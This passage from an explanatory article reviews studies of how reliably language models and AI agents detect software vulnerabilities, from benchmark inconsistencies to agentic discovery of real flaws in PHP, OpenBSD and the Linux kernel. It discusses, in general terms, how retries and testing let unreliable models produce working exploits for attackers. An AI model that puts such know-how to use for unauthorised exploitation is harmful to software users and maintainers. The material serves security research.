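The paper gives the average losses as 26.7% and 14.5%, but these are percentage points. When the prompt did not name the type of flaw, the average score halved. The recall figures imply that the original set had 50 vulnerable programs and the rewritten set had 52, but a difference of two programs cannot explain such a large drop.

Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' reliance on superficial features of the code. The models may also have done better on the original Juliet programs because they recognised them, as the programs have been public for years. The test was harsher than SecLLMHolmes, which made one kind of change at a time. It therefore cannot show whether models have become more or less sensitive to a single new name or blank line.

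Wang and colleagues followed the 2023 method more closely. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on code changed with 14 kinds of edit, such as misleading names and safety functions that give no protection. Minor changes still led models to miss vulnerabilities or raise false alarms.

Their framework also repeats each question ten times and scores the consistency of the answers, whether or not they are right. Other recent figures on repeatability are scarce, but there is little reason to think that inconsistent answers have gone away. Zibaeirad notes that even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same output each time, and Liu and Gao found that rewording a prompt without changing its content could reverse a model's verdict.

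### Did the tests withhold the code that models needed?

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests like these make models look worse than they are. Whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere in the project, so a sensible answer can count as wrong if the test leaves that code out.

The researchers give the example of CVE-2017-7875, in which a message-length counter is too small and wraps around. The patch gives the counter a larger type. When they showed GPT-4o only the patched function, it warned that a call to `erealloc`, which requests more memory, might fail and return a NULL pointer. That concern would be reasonable for the standard function `realloc`. But `erealloc` is the project's own function, and the patched function alone doesn't show that `erealloc` calls another function to shut the program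 down if it cannot get the memory.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and several from the Qwen and Llama families, on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. Without the surrounding code, most models were right 50% to 55% of the time. When they added the functions called by the suspect code, up to two levels deep, along with the relevant data types and global variables, DeepSeek-R1 was right 67% of the time. It judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nearly 80% of its reports of vulnerable code were correct.

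Besides adding code, the prompts behind the 67% result marked the statements relevant to the known flaw and told the model to concentrate on them. The researchers also changed the scoring. If a model reported a different flaw in patched code, they told it to disregard that flaw and try again, up to four times. This is fair, since the code might have had another flaw, but it helps the model. The gain from 50–55% to 67% therefore overstates the effect of context alone.

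Even the best models missed about half of the vulnerabilities. More reasoning brought little improvement, with o3-mini gaining less than five percentage points when it used five times as many reasoning tokens. Reasoning sometimes made the answer worse. The researchers examined 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 had wrongly flagged and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 had correctly cleared. In six of them, DeepSeek-R1 had first reached the right conclusion and then reversed it.

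Li and colleagues list SecLLMHolmes among the tests that lacked context. They have a good case for its 30 real-world scenarios, which Ullah and colleagues cut down to fit the models' limits. In the `erealloc` example, Ullah and colleagues' trimming method might have kept `erealloc`, but it would have removed the function that shuts the program down, because the flawed function does not call that function directly. Missing context may also explain some of GPT-4's poor results on real code.

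The objection about missing context does not apply to the 48 hand-written scenarios, which are complete short programs. A model can judge each one from its code and a knowledge of standard libraries. Missing context cannot explain why models gave different answers to the same question about the character encoder, or why a new function name changed their verdicts.

Some of the newer studies also showed models only part of a program. Liu and Gao used isolated functions, and Hu and colleagues used excerpts. In the VERA experiments, models flagged 75% of the functions that failed to release a resource, but also 73% of the safe ones. The code that released the resource was often outside the excerpt, and the models tended to treat it as missing.

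But the ten models Lu and colleagues tested did barely better than chance even with context, which included calling functions up to three levels away, called functions, data types and global variables. Unlike Li and colleagues, Lu and colleagues did not mark the important lines, so the models had to find them.

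## How do AI systems find real vulnerabilities despite these mistakes?

AI systems find real vulnerabilities because they no longer have to rely on a single judgement. An agent, which is a language model working in a loop with tools, can look up the code it needs, propose a flaw and run the program to check whether the flaw is real. It can make many wrong guesses and still be useful, because testing removes most of them before a person sees them.

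### Flaws in widely used software

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the vulnerabilities could, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with finding a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol. It also credits another firm, Wiz, with finding both vulnerabilities independently.

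GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right verdict on only 59% of functions when Hu and colleagues tested it on use-after-free flaws. Both PHP vulnerabilities include a use-after-free flaw.

Saying that AI found these flaws is a simplification, partly because experienced researchers directed the work. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), from the Wiz team, reports that the underlying flaws were decades old and that the hard part was building an exploit, meaning working code that takes advantage of a flaw. This took many rounds of testing and debugging, and AI models cut the time for adapting an exploit to several applications down to hours. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes one bug as a two-year-old problem that had already stumped developers.

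Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview worked with less human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost all of which the model found without human intervention after an initial prompt. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It combined a normally harmless missing check with an integer overflow and a NULL pointer, and it let an attacker crash a machine over the network. When Anthropic published the results in April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so outsiders could examine only a few.

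The largest single result came in November. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them, for $1.2 million. Each flaw could give a user with limited access full control of the machine. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system had reproduced 1,724 findings, so many were duplicates. If Fadilpašić (2026) is right in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already publicly discussing a third of the 948, not all of them were new discoveries.

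OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they praise, but the maintainers' own records are consistent with the companies' claims. TechSpot (2026) cites figures from the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman showing that the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. That count includes flaws that people found without AI.

### How running the program catches wrong guesses

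Anthropic's researchers put a copy of the software and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the agent to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging code if necessary. It repeats these steps until it either gives up or has a bug report with an input that demonstrates the flaw.

The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet gets a 5. Many agents then work in parallel, each starting from a different file so that they don't all find the same bug. Finally, another agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

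For memory errors, a tool called AddressSanitizer makes the test much more reliable by stopping a program when it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers about whether the character encoder in SecLLMHolmes could write past its buffer. An agent could run the encoder on 31 ampersands, and AddressSanitizer would report the write outside the 129-byte buffer. The same input would produce no report from a correctly patched version.

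Running the program also helps catch wrong explanations, because an agent that blames the wrong line will usually write an input that triggers nothing, and the test will fail. An agent can also open a file to read what an unfamiliar function does, which the models in most tests without tools could not do. Carlini and colleagues write that they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and that all of them turned out to be real.

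That record does not extend to every type of flaw. SQL injection and missing permission checks do not usually crash a program, so someone has to design a separate test for each. A crash is also weak evidence that a flaw is serious. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of automated testing had missed, but Anthropic's researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. Failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that the code is safe.

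### Why repetition needs a check

Suppose, to take invented figures, that one run of an agent finds a particular flaw with probability 0.08. It then misses the flaw with probability 0.92. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of fifty finds it is

1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 0.98

A model that fails 92% of the time on one attempt therefore finds the flaw almost every time over fifty.

False reports also accumulate over repeated runs. If each run has a 30% chance of producing one, fifty runs will produce about 15, alongside about four correct reports of the same flaw. A programmer would have to read all 19 reports, and about four in five would be wrong. A test that rejects every false report leaves only the four correct ones.

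Strict testing can miss real flaws, because an agent may spot one and fail to demonstrate it. If the agent can demonstrate only half of the real flaws it spots, the chance of finding a flaw falls to 0.04 per run, and fifty runs find it 87% of the time, though more runs can make up the difference.

The assumption of independence matters more. The 0.08 might be an average over many flaws, half of which the model finds 16% of the time and half of which it never finds. Fifty runs would then find about 50% of the flaws, nearly all of them from the first half, and another thousand runs would barely change that. Repetition helps when a model's answers vary, like GPT-4's answers about the encoder, but not when the model makes the same error every time.

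Real searches also spread their runs over many files. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

### Tests of models with tools

An early experiment shows how much difference retries made. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, compared it with two other OpenAI models. The experiment used a version of the web server Nginx into which the organisers of a US government competition had inserted flaws.

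The model had to write a separate input to trigger each of 14 flaws. The researchers ran the program on each input and counted a success only if the crash detector gave the expected report. After a failure, the model was given the output, criticised its own attempt and tried again, for up to eight attempts in all.

| Model | Flaws triggered on the first try | Flaws triggered within eight tries | Total cost |
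|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 5 of 14 | 11 of 14 | $31 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 | $75 |
| o1-mini | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 | $16 |

Retries more than doubled o1-preview's score but raised GPT-4o's by only one flaw, so retrying helped little unless the model could learn from its failures. The test also gave no credit for near misses. For one flaw, o1-preview correctly identified the part of the request that the server handled badly, but could not write an input that triggered the flaw. SecLLMHolmes might have marked that explanation as correct.

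The task was easier than a real search because the researchers gave the models the files that contained the flaw and told them which crash report to aim for. The prompts in SecLLMHolmes also specified where to look and what to look for.

Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, tested a task closer to the 2023 one. Their benchmark, JITVul, covers 879 CVEs of 91 types and links each vulnerable function to the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it. Agents that alternated between reasoning and actions, and used information from other functions in the project, were better than plain models at telling vulnerable code from safe code. But both agents and plain models were inconsistent, sometimes misidentifying flaws and sometimes reading too much into the checks meant to prevent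 them.

Three of the SecLLMHolmes researchers, Ullah, Pearce and Stringhini, later helped to build a system of agents themselves. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, present CVE-GENIE, which reproduces known vulnerabilities so that researchers can use them in tests. It divides the work into four stages:

- **Processor:** collects the vulnerable version of the software and the public information about the flaw, including the patch where there is one.
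- **Builder:** installs the software so that it runs. One agent explores the project and plans the installation, because the instructions that come with software are often wrong or incomplete, and another carries it out.
- **Exploiter:** produces an input or program that triggers the flaw.
- **Verifier:** writes a test that checks whether the flaw was really triggered.

The system pairs agents that do the work with critics that look for mistakes. The paper justifies this design by citing SecLLMHolmes as evidence that models reason unreliably, so the system should not rely on any one answer.

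CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. They came from 267 projects in 22 programming languages and covered 141 types of flaw, including many that do not cause a crash. In an earlier project by other researchers, people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux vulnerabilities. OpenAI's o3, working alone, could not complete the whole process for any CVE.

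Reproducing a known flaw is much easier than discovering a new one, because the public description often explains what is wrong. The 51% figure therefore doesn't measure how many unknown flaws such a system would find.

Discovery does not always require an agent either. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan used the same o3 model, without any tools, to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. But Heelan was already auditing that part of the kernel, so an expert had chosen the code and could judge the answer.

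### What remains unreliable

Two companies that sell security products have measured how much results vary between models and between runs. Both have a commercial interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether five other models could find two of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, one in OpenBSD and one in the related system FreeBSD. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model ran eight times per flaw, receiving the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability. A model named the right function as its main finding in only 3 of the 80 runs, and no model gave a complete explanation.

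The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the function with the flaw. Opus 4.6 described at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. Gemini missed the flaw in all eight, a consistent failure that more runs would not fix. DeepSeek-R1 described the flaw correctly in one run but then concluded that the code was safe, much as chat-bison had done with a command injection in 2023.

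Semgrep describes its whole-file test as following Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's agents could run the program and test their guesses, while Semgrep compared models' answers to a prompt. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard these flaws are to spot by reading than of what agents built on the same models could find. Semgrep also looked for only one flaw per file and did not establish whether reports of other flaws were wrong.

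Echo's November 2026 study used newer models and included a validation stage. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects and got 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives, intended behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, 121 remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

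Some of the findings discarded in the drop from 446 to 121 were duplicates of real ones, so the drop is not a false positive rate. The small overlap could mean that the models notice different kinds of flaw, as Echo suggests, or that each found a roughly random subset of a large number of flaws. Running the same model several times would help distinguish these explanations, but the article gives no such comparison. Either way, if one model finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that the software is safe.

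The models exaggerated the flaws' severity. They rated 55 of the 121 as high or critical, but automated tests confirmed only 31 of those at high severity. Anthropic reports that human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of 198 reports. The two results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic sends its experts the most severe findings after an initial selection.

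### The work of checking reports

Automatic tests reduce the work of checking but do not eliminate it. Daubois (2026), a member of the PHP security team, explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that someone must read each report and try to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict. A small group of volunteers and contractors does this work. Barron (2026) writes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that AI tools have brought an influx of reports, and that the PHP Foundation took on an extra developer for a short period to help. Many of the reports describe problems that fall outside PHP's definition of a vulnerability but are still worth fixing, so even a useful report can add to the backlog.

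The people who find the flaws face the same bottleneck. mathewsachin (2026), a blogger, quotes Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini as saying he has "so many bugs in the Linux kernel that I can’t report" because no one has validated them yet. OpenAI describes a system in which agents filter out likely false positives and security engineers then confirm the strongest findings by hand.

Repairs need checking too. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark in which the best agent correctly fixed 59% of flaws in C and C++ code, and 31% were not fixed by any agent. Human experts can also get repairs wrong. Wiz wrote in October that the PHP patch eliminated all variants of the problem, but Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported on 19 November that one of the original fixes had been incomplete.

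### What unreliability costs an attacker

The 2023 paper tested chat models as assistants for developers, so its scores are a poor guide to how much the models could help an attacker. SecLLMHolmes counted false alarms as errors, which makes sense for a developer. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can discard wrong guesses after testing them privately on a copy of the software.

A system that can retry and run tests can therefore still succeed when its model scores low on single judgements. In the invented example above, the model was wrong 92% of the time and the system still found the flaw. This also applies to defenders, but they have to find and fix every serious flaw, and then get users to install the fixes.

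An attacker using an unreliable model still has to spend money and time on failed runs, and a search may find only flaws that crash a program without giving control of it. Testing is also harder when the attacker has no copy of the target, because defenders may notice failed attempts on a live system. They may also find and fix the same flaw in the meantime.

Models also used to struggle to turn flaws into exploits. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic employees with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

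Restricting one model leaves others available. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, cost about $22 to run in Echo's study and found confirmed flaws that Claude Mythos 5.1 missed. It was also the worst of the three at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit, so anyone using it would have to spend more on testing.
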